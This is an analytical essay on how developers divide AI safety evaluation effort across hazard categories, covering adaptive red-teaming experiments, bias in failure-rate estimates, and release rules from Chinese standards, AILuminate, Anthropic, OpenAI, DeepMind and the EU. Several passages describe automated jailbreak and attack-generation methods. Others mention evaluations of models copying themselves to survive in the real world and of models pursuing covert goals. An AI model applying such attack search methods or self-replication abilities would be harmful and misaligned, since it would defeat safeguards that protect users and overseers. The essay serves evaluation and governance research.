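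### An attacker who needs one weak category

A Blotto game describes the release decision fairly well if an independent red team wants to block the model. If release requires passing three of five hazard categories, the red team needs three failures to block it, so the developer and the red team can each concede two categories and still win.

The comparison fails once the model is released. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon doesn't also have to defeat the safeguards against cyberattacks and manipulation. If an attacker wins by finding one weak category, the developer has to hold all five, and conceding two means losing. An all-pass gate therefore represents the contest after release, even if the developer used a majority gate to decide on release. A presidential candidate who gives up on a state and still wins has the full powers of the office, but a hazard category that the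 developer gives up on remains open to everyone who uses the model.

Effort should still go to the decisive contests, but the developer can no longer concede any of them. Suppose the developer has 100 units of effort to spend on safeguards, and an attacker has 10 units and spends them all on one category. Under the lottery rule, if the developer splits its effort evenly across five categories, the attacker has a 33% chance of success. If the developer protects only three categories, with a third of its effort in each, the chance falls to 23% in those three and rises to 100% in the other two. An attacker who doesn't care which harm to cause would choose an unprotected category.

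Rinott, Scarsini and Yu (2012), in *A Colonel Blotto Gladiator Game*, reach a similar conclusion about the stronger side in a different contest. Two teams of gladiators fight one duel at a time until one team is eliminated, and each team decides beforehand how to divide its strength among its members. The stronger team should always divide its strength equally, while a much weaker team should give all its strength to one gladiator. When each team has five gladiators and one team has twice the total strength of the other, the weaker team wins 19% of the time if it concentrates its strength and 14% if it spreads it. Conceding a category is even more dangerous for a developer than leaving one gladiator weak is for the stronger team, because an attacker needs to get past only one set of safeguards, while the lone gladiator must defeat all five opponents.

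Blotto players commit their troops at the same time, so a player can protect a thin front by making the allocation unpredictable. Someone misusing a model has the advantage of acting after the developer has divided its effort, and can find the weak category by reading any published test results or trying each category in turn. Randomizing the division therefore doesn't help the developer much.

An even split is best only if the harms are equally bad. Suppose one category would cause four times as much harm as each of the others, and the attacker chooses the target with the greatest expected harm. The developer should then spend 65 units on the worst category and 8.75 on each of the rest, which makes the expected harm the same in all five. The attacker would succeed in 13% of attempts in the worst category and 53% in any other.

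Many attackers probably have a particular harm in mind and wouldn't switch to an easier one. If equal numbers want each kind of harm, the developer minimizes total expected harm by spending 40 units on the worst category and 15 on each of the others. A weak category then helps only the attackers who want that harm, so it does less damage than it would if attackers were willing to switch. It can even make sense to leave a category unprotected. If four categories were equally harmful and the fifth was less than about a twelfth as harmful, the developer should spend nothing on the fifth. The developer would be neglecting that category because its harm is minor, whereas a majority gate lets a developer abandon a category because it is hard to pass.

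## Experiments that shift red-teaming effort during a test

Someone misusing a released model can try one hazard category after another, then concentrate on one where the model misbehaves. A red team can do the same before release by moving its effort toward areas where it has already found failures. Recent experiments show that this finds many more failures than dividing the same budget evenly. A release gate, however, needs evidence of whether each category is above or below its threshold.

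### Choosing the next trial

The simplest method is a uniform split, in which every category gets the same number of trials whatever the results.

Failure-rate weighting assigns the next trial to the category with the highest observed failure rate. Testers usually add some randomness, for example by following this rule 90% of the time and choosing a category at random otherwise, so that a few lucky passes early on don't permanently exclude a category.

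Severity weighting multiplies the observed failure rate by a score for how bad a failure would be. A category that fails 10% of the time with a severity of 5 then ranks above one that fails 40% of the time with a severity of 1.

Thompson sampling accounts for how uncertain each failure rate is. It starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After *f* failures in *n* trials, the rate has a Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1) distribution, which has a mean of (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and narrows with more trials. Before each trial, the tester draws one random rate from each category's distribution and tests the category with the highest draw. Suppose the model has failed four of five trials in one category and none of five in a second, and a third is untested. The untested category's draw beats the first category's 29% of the time, while the second category's draw does so less than 1% of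 the time. The tester can also multiply each draw by a severity score.

### Seventy airline scenarios

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) compared all of these methods on an AI agent that handles airline bookings. They used 70 scenarios, 50 from the public benchmark τ-bench and 20 of their own, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer. They recorded 824 trials, between 6 and 17 per scenario. The agent never failed in 24 of the scenarios. Each scenario had a fixed severity score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action.

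They then replayed the recorded trials instead of running new ones for each method. Whenever a method chose a scenario, it received the next result from a shuffled list of that scenario's trials, with no repeats. They tested every method on the same 30 shuffles, with budgets from 50 to 700 trials. The main outcome was the total severity of the failures found, as a percentage of what an "oracle" with access to every result in advance could find.

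| Method | Oracle's total found, 50 trials | 100 | 300 | 700 | Budget spent on never-failing scenarios, 100 trials | 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform split | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% | 34.5% | 34.3% |
| Failure-rate weighting | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% | 5.1% | 21.9% |
| Severity weighting | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% | 5.0% | 21.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% | 2.4% | 23.0% |
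| Thompson sampling with scenario features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% | 2.3% | 23.4% |

The last method also uses features known before testing, such as whether a scenario involves a payment, to predict failure rates in untested scenarios. With 50 trials, it found about three and a half times as much total severity as the uniform split. The features gave a statistically significant advantage over ordinary Thompson sampling only at budgets of 50 and 100 trials. At 300 and 500, both versions of Thompson sampling were well ahead of severity weighting, which kept exploring at the same rate throughout.

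Severity weighting mostly changed which failures the tester found. Multiplying the reported cost by the reported failures per dollar gives about 42 failures in 50 trials for both failure-rate weighting and severity weighting. The failures found under severity weighting were more serious, averaging 4.9 out of 5, compared with 4.0 under failure-rate weighting.

The adaptive methods spent far more on never-failing scenarios at a budget of 700 trials because they ran out of recorded trials from the other scenarios. Never-failing scenarios accounted for about a third of the 824 recorded trials, leaving roughly 550 from the others, so any method had to spend about 150 of its 700 trials on the never-failing ones. In a live test, where the tester can repeat any scenario indefinitely, Thompson sampling would have kept concentrating on the scenarios that failed.

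Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that they studied one kind of task, set severity by a fixed rule, and ignored the possibility that similar scenarios fail for similar reasons. They also warn that a scenario with few trials is unexamined, not verified safe. A more important limit for dangerous capabilities is that the agent failed in roughly 42% of the trials, although the paper describes failures as rare, so a tester learned quickly where to look. If every scenario had a failure rate of 1%, the first 50 trials would probably show no failures, and an adaptive method would have no results to guide it.

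### Twelve kinds of risk

In *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a team at Microsoft Research shifted testing effort among 12 kinds of risk, including jailbreaks, false statements, and agents that give themselves more permissions than they need. One model, the Challenger, writes a test for the target model. A third model, the Judge, decides from the target's response whether the target failed.

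CART first tests each kind of risk once, then picks the kind of risk for most tests by Thompson sampling, using the number of failures so far. Every fourth test instead starts from a stored benchmark case if one is available. CART also chooses among 12 strategies for constructing a test, and the Challenger has to vary features such as the setting, language and format so that it doesn't keep repeating one successful prompt.

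The experiments covered seven target models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. CART had 1,000 rounds for 76 cases based mostly on security frameworks, 1,000 for 760 cases from benchmarks of harmful requests, and 3,200 for 3,254 agent cases. The baseline sent the stored prompts to the target unchanged. CART produced a higher failure rate than the baseline for every target that had one, and the difference was greatest on the agent cases, where the stored prompts produced almost no failures.

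It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from shifting effort. The baseline never rewrote prompts, so CART differed from it in both what it tested and how it worded the tests. No version rewrote prompts while splitting effort evenly. The budgets also differed, with only 76 stored prompts in the first collection compared with 1,000 adaptive rounds.

A further experiment suggests that rewriting matters a lot. With Kimi as the target, the team tried all 49 combinations of seven Challengers and seven Judges on the first collection. When Claude wrote the tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged them, as in the main experiments, CART found a 9.7% failure rate, compared with 4.1% for the stored prompts. When GPT-5.5 wrote the tests for the same Judge, the rate was 77%. The choice of Challenger accounted for 74% of the variation, and the choice of Judge for 6%. All 49 combinations used the same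 rule for allocating effort, so a developer that copied the rule but used a weaker Challenger might find few of these failures.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the effect of any component. Their results lack confidence intervals and complete baselines. They propose a future comparison with fixed and randomly expanded test sets at matched budgets.

One run of 99 rounds shows how quickly effort can concentrate. The first 12 tests, one for each kind of risk, found no failures. The first failure came in round 13, and 58 of the remaining 87 tests went to two kinds. The other ten averaged about four tests each over the whole run. If four tests find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

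### Other comparisons at equal budgets

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, studied prompts that seem safe after a few tries. They sampled five responses from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, to each of 5,694 harmful or risky prompts. For 4,923 prompts, none of the five responses was unsafe. In a separate run of 150 responses per prompt, 790 of those 4,923 prompts produced at least one unsafe response. A predictor trained only on the first run ranked the 4,923 prompts by risk. The top tenth contained 25.4% of the 790 hidden failures, compared with the 10% expected in a random tenth. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the top tenth contained 18.7% of the hidden failures.

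This is a real gain on rarer failures than those in the airline study, but three-quarters of the hidden failures lay outside the top tenth. Broadwater and Broadwater write, "Discovery efficiency is not safety certification." Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed, a much simpler method, did nearly as well for Qwen.

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses cheap substitutes (simulators or related systems) to choose which tests to run on the real system. It reports that this finds up to twice as many failures as the strongest alternative with the same number of real tests.

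It is less clear how large the budget must be for adaptation to help. Adaptation's advantage in the airline study was largest with the fewest trials, but *Red-Bandit* (2025), which uses a similar method to choose among styles of attack, beat its main rival only when it had enough queries to explore. The airline methods had an easier start because failures were common and most of the methods were given the severity of each scenario in advance.

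In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost when tasks are chosen to find failures. They compared ways of choosing 100 of the 500 software-repair tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each selection was fixed before testing, so the comparison separates the effect of seeking difficult tasks from the effect of reacting to results. When a language model picked the tasks it judged hardest, a typical agent failed 53 of them, compared with about 27 in a random selection. But the failure rate on the hard tasks differed from the agent's rate on the full benchmark by about 26 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the random selection. Sorting the tasks into categories and taking from each in turn reduced the error to 1.8 points but found only 29 failures. This method wasn't reliably more accurate than random selection. On a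 set of programming-contest problems, it was off by 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection.

### A failure hunter at a release gate

Suppose a developer with a threshold of 5% has the same 600 results that illustrated the thresholding bandit, which sends trials to the categories that are hardest to classify. The table shows where effort would go under three aims. The first row of shares gives each category's chance of receiving the next trial. The other two rows give each category's share of trials in a long test if the true rates equal the observed ones.

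| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures / trials | 1/100 | 2/100 | 4/100 | 11/200 | 12/100 |
| Find failures (Thompson sampling) | under 1% | under 1% | 2% | 2% | **95%** |
| Estimate the average failure rate | 10% | 14% | 20% | 23% | **33%** |
| Classify every category | 3% | 5% | 28% | **63%** | 1% |

Thompson sampling would almost certainly choose E, even though its result is the least in doubt. If E's true failure rate were 5%, it would produce 12 or more failures in 100 trials only about 0.4% of the time. If 380 of the next 400 trials went to E, the standard error of its failure rate would fall from about 3.2 to 1.5 percentage points, but E would still fail. C and D, which are close to the threshold and could provide the third pass that a majority gate requires, would gain perhaps ten trials each.

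Severity weighting doesn't solve this. It may send the trials to a more severe category, but once that category has clearly failed, finding more failures there doesn't help the developer decide whether to release the model.

The trials on E may still be worth running if engineers intend to repair it, because different failures can point to different flaws. But finding the same flaw repeatedly is of little use. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) excludes each successful combination of attack instructions from later trials, so the search has to try others.

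A developer that only wants release could use the same kind of method in reverse. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (2026) simulated the task of certifying as many of 12 options as possible, each on four attributes. The adaptive methods concentrated on the options that looked most promising, while the uniform split never gathered enough evidence to certify the good ones. Under a majority gate, such a method would put effort into hazard categories A, B and C and leave E alone. An adaptive method serves whichever aim the developer gives it, so a regulator who is told only that testing was "adaptive" can't know which aim that was.

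The middle row of shares uses Neyman allocation, which makes trials in each category proportional to the standard deviation of a single result, √(*f*(1 − *f*)) for a failure rate of *f*. This gives the most precise estimate of an average that counts every category equally. Since the true rates are unknown, *TS-Neyman* (2026) adapts Thompson sampling by drawing a plausible variance for each group and sending the next trial where it would most improve the estimate. The gains are usually smaller than in a search for failures. In the experiments of *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), the best practical allocation had 16% lower squared error than uniform sampling. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that noisy early estimates, such as a small preliminary test might produce, can make Neyman allocation less efficient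 than an even split.

### Correcting the failure rates

A failure rate pooled over all trials depends on how the developer divides them. For Model X, another 400 trials, 380 of them on E, would raise the pooled rate from 5.0% to about 7.7%. The distortion was larger in the airline study, where the best method found about 44 failures in 50 trials, an apparent failure rate of 87%, although the agent failed about 42% of all the recorded trials.

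Fixed weights correct the average across categories, but the rate within each category can also be wrong. Suppose a category's true failure rate is 10%, and the red team abandons it if the first ten trials are clean but otherwise runs 100 more. It abandons the category 35% of the time and records a rate of zero. Across all outcomes, the observed rate averages 6.8%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that further trials correct an early result that was too high, but one that was too low stays uncorrected because testing stops. For a red team looking for failures, this makes categories seem safer than they are.

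If the red team instead stopped at the first failure, the observed rate in the same category would be biased upward, averaging 26%. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that favoring options with high results lowers their averages, while stopping on a high result, or choosing an option to report because its result is high, raises them. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for these biases, and *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) analyzes how far standard bandit methods distort them.

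A third problem arises when testers choose the prompts within a category that seem most likely to fail. If they record the probability of choosing each prompt, they can correct for it. With *M* trials drawn from a pool of *N* prompts, where *q* is the probability of drawing a given prompt and *y* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the corrected failure rate is

(1/*M*) × Σ *y*/(*Nq*).

Suppose 100 prompts in a category fail 30% of the time and the other 900 fail 1% of the time, so the average failure rate is 3.9%. If testers use 80 of 100 trials on the risky prompts, they should see about 24 failures, an unweighted failure rate of about 24%. The formula counts each failure on a risky prompt as one-eighth of a failure and each failure on an ordinary prompt as 4.5 failures, which brings the expected estimate back to 3.9%. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes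 a version for prompts that testers use only once, with weights that change as the pool shrinks.

The correction makes the estimate less stable. In the example, the 20 ordinary prompts produce no failures 82% of the time, and the estimate is then about 3.0%. A single failure among them raises it to about 7.5%, so one result can push the category above a 5% threshold. *Generative Active Testing* (2026) reports a case in which very small selection probabilities made the weights vary so much that the uncorrected average was more accurate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that where the sampling rarely reached the relevant failures, weighted estimates could be far below the directly counted rate, or far above it if one rare failure happened to appear.

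CART's failure rates can't be corrected this way, because its Challenger writes new prompts whose probabilities are unknown. More testing doesn't help either. When the team extended the runs in which GPT-5.5 wrote tests for Kimi, each cumulative failure rate changed by at most 1.5 percentage points between 225 and 285 tests, but the rates settled between 28% and 77%, depending on the Judge. Each rate reflects what a particular search found, so a developer shouldn't compare it with a threshold meant for an ordinary failure rate.

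Maji and Ghose Chowdhury recommend separate budgets for finding failures and for estimating reliability. A developer could first look for failures and repair them, then run fresh trials in each category, with the number set in advance. Only the fresh trials would count toward the release decision.

If the threshold concerns what a determined attacker could achieve, the fresh trials should use the prompts found by the search, because averaging them with harmless-looking prompts would hide the danger. The developer should still run the best attacks again, since those that did best in the search probably succeeded partly by luck. It also has to specify how many attempts an attacker gets. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) avoided comparing results numerically when differences in test procedures changed what was measured. The same caution applies to a gate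 that compares one category's result after ten attempts with another's after a thousand.

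## Rules in force: pooled scores and separate thresholds

No published standard or company framework is known to allow a model's release because it passed most of its hazard categories. A Chinese national standard and an industry benchmark come close by pooling results, so that good behavior on one hazard can make up for bad behavior on another. The leading AI companies and the European Union judge each hazard separately, and usually respond to a bad result by requiring safeguards against that hazard. Companies publish their policies more readily than the reasoning behind particular releases, so some may still decide internally by counting passes.

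### China's 90% rule

The clearest pooled-score gate is GB/T 45654-2025, a Chinese standard for companies that offer generative AI to the public. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and supports the official filing and registration of those services. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out the standard, which companies including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft.

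The standard lists 31 risks. Seventeen concern discrimination and content that is illegal, violent or politically forbidden. The other 14 concern commercial violations, the rights of other people, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. None of the 31 is specifically about biological weapons or cyberattacks, so the standard is a practical example of a pooled gate but offers little information about the most serious hazards.

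The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. An assessor draws at least 1,000 at random and calculates the qualified rate, which is the share of responses that contain none of the 31 risks. The rate must be at least 90% when people judge the responses, and again when automatic tools do. An appendix of reference methods sets minimum numbers of questions:

| | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Total | Share of a 2,000-question bank |
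|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal content and discrimination | 17 | 50 | 850 | 42.5% |
| All other risks | 14 | 20 | 280 | 14% |
| Left for the provider to place | | | 870 | 43.5% |

Each question counts equally, so a risk's weight is its share of the bank. A model that fails all the questions for a 50-question risk loses 2.5 percentage points. If it fails three such risks completely, it loses 7.5 points, but it would almost certainly still pass on a draw of 1,000 questions if it answered everything else acceptably. With four, it would pass slightly more than half the time. It could also fail every question for ten of the 20-question risks before its qualified rate for the whole bank fell below 90%.

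How the provider allocates the 870 free questions can decide the result even when the model fails only some of the questions on each risk. Suppose a model fails 40% of the questions on eight of the 17 risks in the first group, and 2% of the questions on every other risk. If the provider spreads 2,000 questions evenly over the 31 risks, the failure rate for the bank is 11.8%, and the model has less than a 1% chance of passing on a draw of 1,000. If the provider gives those eight risks only 50 questions each and the rest to the other 23, the failure rate falls to 9.6% and the chance of passing rises to about 75%.

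A larger bank allows even more failures, because the minimum number of questions per risk doesn't grow with it. A provider could write 12,000 questions, keep to the minimum on 30 risks and put the rest on the one its model handles best. The model could then fail every question on the other 30 risks and still have a qualified rate of about 91%. The standard also calls for a representative bank, so an assessor should reject this one, but the numerical minimums alone would allow it. There is no public evidence that providers arrange their banks this way.

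The draw also provides little information about individual risks. If 1,000 questions are drawn from a bank of 2,000, a risk with 50 questions in the bank will have about 25 in the draw, and a risk with 20 will have about ten. If the model answers all ten acceptably, its true failure rate on that risk could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To learn more about a particular risk, an assessor would have to draw more questions on it.

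Separate refusal tests partly make up for this. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, including at least 20 on each of the 17 risks in the first group. It writes at least 500 more that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, gender and health. An assessor draws at least 300 questions from each set, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the first and at most 5% of the second. The limit on unnecessary refusals prevents a provider from passing the content test with a model that refuses everything.

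The refusal test is also harder to pass when the model neglects a risk. A model that refused none of the 20 questions on one risk but all the others would pass about 95% of the time. If it refused none of the questions on two risks, it would almost always fail.

The model's output complies only if it meets every requirement, so a good qualified rate can't offset a bad refusal rate. One requirement is a pooled score, and others cover documentation and the labeling of generated images and videos. The standard is stricter about training data. A provider can't use a source if more than 5% of that source's content is illegal or harmful, however clean the other sources are.

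A provider that only wanted to pass would first repair the risks with the most failures in its own question bank, which need not be the worst hazards. The State Administration for Market Regulation standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. This is a sensible way to find what needs repair, but a good score on the same questions afterward might show only that the model had learned them. The provider has to update the content test bank at least monthly, which reduces this problem if enough questions change. A note with the English translation questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given competition among Chinese AI companies.

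### AILuminate and its two levels of grades

AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit association MLCommons, also pools results, but developers can't choose how to divide the trials. The official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). Within each hazard, half of the prompts imitate a malicious or vulnerable user who asks directly, and half imitate one who knows a few simple tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Developers can practice on a separate set of 12,000 prompts.

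The benchmark gives one grade for all the responses and a separate grade for each hazard. Every grade except the top one depends on how the system's rate of violating responses compares with that of a reference system. The reference rate is the higher of the rates for the two safest small open-weight models.

| Grade | Rate of violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
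| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

Ghosh and colleagues intend the overall grade to help people without technical training answer questions such as "Should I release this system?" A developer that relied on this grade alone would be using a pooled score to decide on release. Suppose the reference rate is 2%, both overall and for each hazard. A system that violates the rules in 7% of responses on indiscriminate weapons and 0.4% on each of the other hazards has an overall rate of 0.95%. Its overall grade is Very Good, but its grade for indiscriminate weapons is Poor.

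The hazard grades show that weakness, which is a considerable advantage over a single score. But MLCommons doesn't require anyone to act on them. As with any equally weighted pooled score, a developer that wanted the best overall grade would work on whichever hazard was easiest to improve.

Equal weights don't reflect how severe the harms are, though they are easy to defend as neutral. Defamation gets 1,000 prompts, the same number as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons combined. A system gets an Excellent grade for a hazard if it has at most one violation in 1,000 responses. If its true violation rate were 0.3%, three times the limit, it would still get that grade about 20% of the time. The overall grade is more precise because it uses all 12,000 responses, but it doesn't show which hazards the violations came from.

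The largest source of error that Ghosh and colleagues observed is the automatic judge, and more prompts wouldn't remove that error. They designed the judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it often marks safe responses as violations. The same bias affects the reference system's results, so it changes the grades less than the raw rates, but the uncertainty can still span more than one grade. The benchmark also assigns each violation to the hazard in the prompt, even if the response is dangerous for a different reason.

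The prompts don't simulate expert attackers, who Ghosh and colleagues expect would get unsafe responses at a substantially higher rate. In a preliminary study for the project, the company PRISM Eval used an automated search that raised prompts' effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons has since published a draft benchmark for jailbreaks. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a Good grade means that a system seems no riskier than the reference within the hazards tested, not that it is free of risk.

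### Anthropic's count of five tasks

An early Anthropic threshold for autonomy was the closest thing to a majority rule in a company framework, though it counted tasks within one hazard. The company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for stronger protections if a model had a 50% aggregate success rate on a set of tasks. These were to be simpler steps toward a model copying itself and surviving in the real world, and each would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours.

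A later evaluation used five tasks and counted a task as completed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. The threshold was a majority of the tasks, or at least three of the five. Success was the dangerous result, so reaching the threshold led to stricter safeguards instead of permission to release.

Allowing ten attempts per task made the test much more sensitive. A model that succeeded in only 6.7% of attempts on each task would have a 50% chance of completing each one, and so a 50% chance of reaching the threshold. With one attempt per task, its chance of reaching the threshold would be about 0.3%.

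The count could still hide an uneven result. A model that always succeeded at two tasks and never at the other three would have stayed below the threshold, even if those two were the most dangerous. This matters less than it would if the tasks covered different hazards, because they were all meant as rough measures of one ability.

Anthropic had described the five tasks as placeholders, and in October 2024 it replaced the threshold with ones about AI research. By May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company used software engineering tasks of two to eight hours only as an early checkpoint. If a model couldn't do a wide range of them by itself, Anthropic would treat it as below both research thresholds. This saves budget because a test that takes relatively few resources can make two harder ones unnecessary.

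### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Version 2.2, which is no longer in force, is a clear example of separate thresholds. It set two levels of danger for each of two hazards and specified what Anthropic would have to do when a model reached them. It grouped the required protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with separate standards for deployment (preventing misuse) and security (preventing theft of the model).

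| Hazard and level | What the model can do | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, level 3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use such weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security standards |
| The same weapons, level 4 | Substantially improve the weapons programs of moderately resourced states | ASL-4 deployment and security standards expected |
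| AI research, level 4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security standard and a written case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
| AI research, level 5 | Dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling | At least the ASL-4 security standard, and probably a written case |

Under Anthropic's rules, a good result on AI research couldn't make up for a bad one on weapons. If the company couldn't show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.

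However, Anthropic could still deploy a model that had crossed a threshold, provided it first put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need the next level of protection. The rule therefore requires a model to pass every category, either by not being capable enough to be dangerous or by having good enough safeguards.

This makes a strict gate much easier to pass. If the capability test in category *i* has pass probability *p*ᵢ, and adequate safeguards are available in time with probability *s*ᵢ, the category passes with probability

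1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)(1 − *s*ᵢ),

assuming the two are independent. In the A to E example, let *s* be 0.9 for every category.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Release, all must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests only | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 5% |
| Capability tests or safeguards | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 83% |

The chance of release is now slightly higher than the 77% under the majority gate with capability tests only, and the developer hasn't neglected any category. If one set of safeguards covers all five categories and works either in all of them or in none, the chance rises to about 91%. These figures depend heavily on the assumed value of 0.9.

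Extra effort still raises the probability of release most in E. Increasing the chance of adequate safeguards there from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 3.6 percentage points, while the same improvement in A adds 0.2 points. But the effort should now go into building and testing safeguards, since more capability testing will probably only confirm that E is dangerous.

The second route also lets a developer skip a measurement that would take many trials. Category D in the earlier bandit example, for instance, would have taken thousands to settle. Under Anthropic's rule, the developer could treat D as dangerous, apply the safeguards and use the trials elsewhere. This is good for public safety if the safeguards work, so the developer has to test them at least as carefully as it would have tested the model's abilities.

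Separate thresholds protect only against the hazards they cover. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic said it would keep assessing, and left out persuasion because the company thought it didn't understand it well enough. Choosing which hazards to cover is also a decision about where to spend effort, and an omitted hazard can get as little attention as one abandoned under a rule that requires passing only most categories.

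Some models received no comprehensive testing under the policy. Anthropic would run a full assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed, which meant at least four times the effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer could also order one. Otherwise the company could rely on earlier results. Such a rule saves money for models that need closer study, but a developer using it must be fairly sure that general progress is a good guide to progress on each hazard.

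### Anthropic's policy since 2026

Anthropic loosened the link between thresholds and consequences on February 24, 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). GovAI, an AI governance research institute, recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that under the new policy, Anthropic wouldn't stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

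Under that exception, the effect of a test result may depend on what competitors have released. Suppose a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold for biological weapons and the company has no adequate safeguards. The old rule would have stopped the release, but the new one might not. The pivotal probability of the biological category would then fall with each competitor's release, even though the hazard hadn't changed.

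Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of planned protections and periodic risk reports in place of fixed commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls this a plan of action instead of a set of commitments, and argues that it depends mainly on trusting Anthropic. But he notes that existing ASL-3 protections should continue, and that major advances in capability would need approval from senior executives, the board and a trust that oversees the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has sections on external review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

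Anthropic still has thresholds for separate hazards. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated ones for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. For the risk that a model pursues harmful goals of its own, the report argues from eight main claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Such an argument can use evidence that no pass rate would capture, but readers will find it harder to tell in advance which result would change the company's conclusion.

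A company can decide that it has met a threshold without relying on a count of trials, as Anthropic did in November 2026. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. One day before the filing, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

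Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. A developer dividing an evaluation budget therefore can't settle some categories by running more trials on the model about to be released. For those categories, the useful evidence may be records of how fast the company's research is moving.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

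OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also assesses hazards separately. The April 2025 version tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High in one category needs safeguards against that kind of harm before release. At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

OpenAI, for example, classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and released it in September 2026 with restricted cyber functions. The company didn't average the cyber result with results on other hazards, but the rating didn't prevent the model's release. Under a majority gate, OpenAI could have released Astra without those restrictions if enough other categories had passed.

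A restricted release leaves the dangerous ability in the model, so a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards gives the attacker most of what an unrestricted release would have offered. The developer should therefore move much of its cyber budget from measuring the ability, which is no longer in doubt, to attacking the restrictions.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels for particular hazards, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model that reaches one of these levels needs mitigations against that hazard. As with OpenAI's rule, a good result on another hazard doesn't remove the requirement.

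The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary route to complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must decide whether each serious risk they have identified is acceptable, and whether the model's overall risk is acceptable. The overall judgment is an extra condition, so low overall risk doesn't make up for an unacceptable risk in one category, such as cyberattacks.

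This combination can block a model that separate thresholds alone would allow. Suppose the threshold is 5% for each of five hazards, and a model has a failure rate of 4.9% in all of them. It passes every category, but a developer that also required an average of at most 4% would block it. Under both conditions, developers work first on any hazard over its own limit, then on whichever repair reduces the total risk with the least effort. The Code leaves companies to define much of what counts as acceptable, so two signatories could apply the same structure with quite different strictness.

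Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

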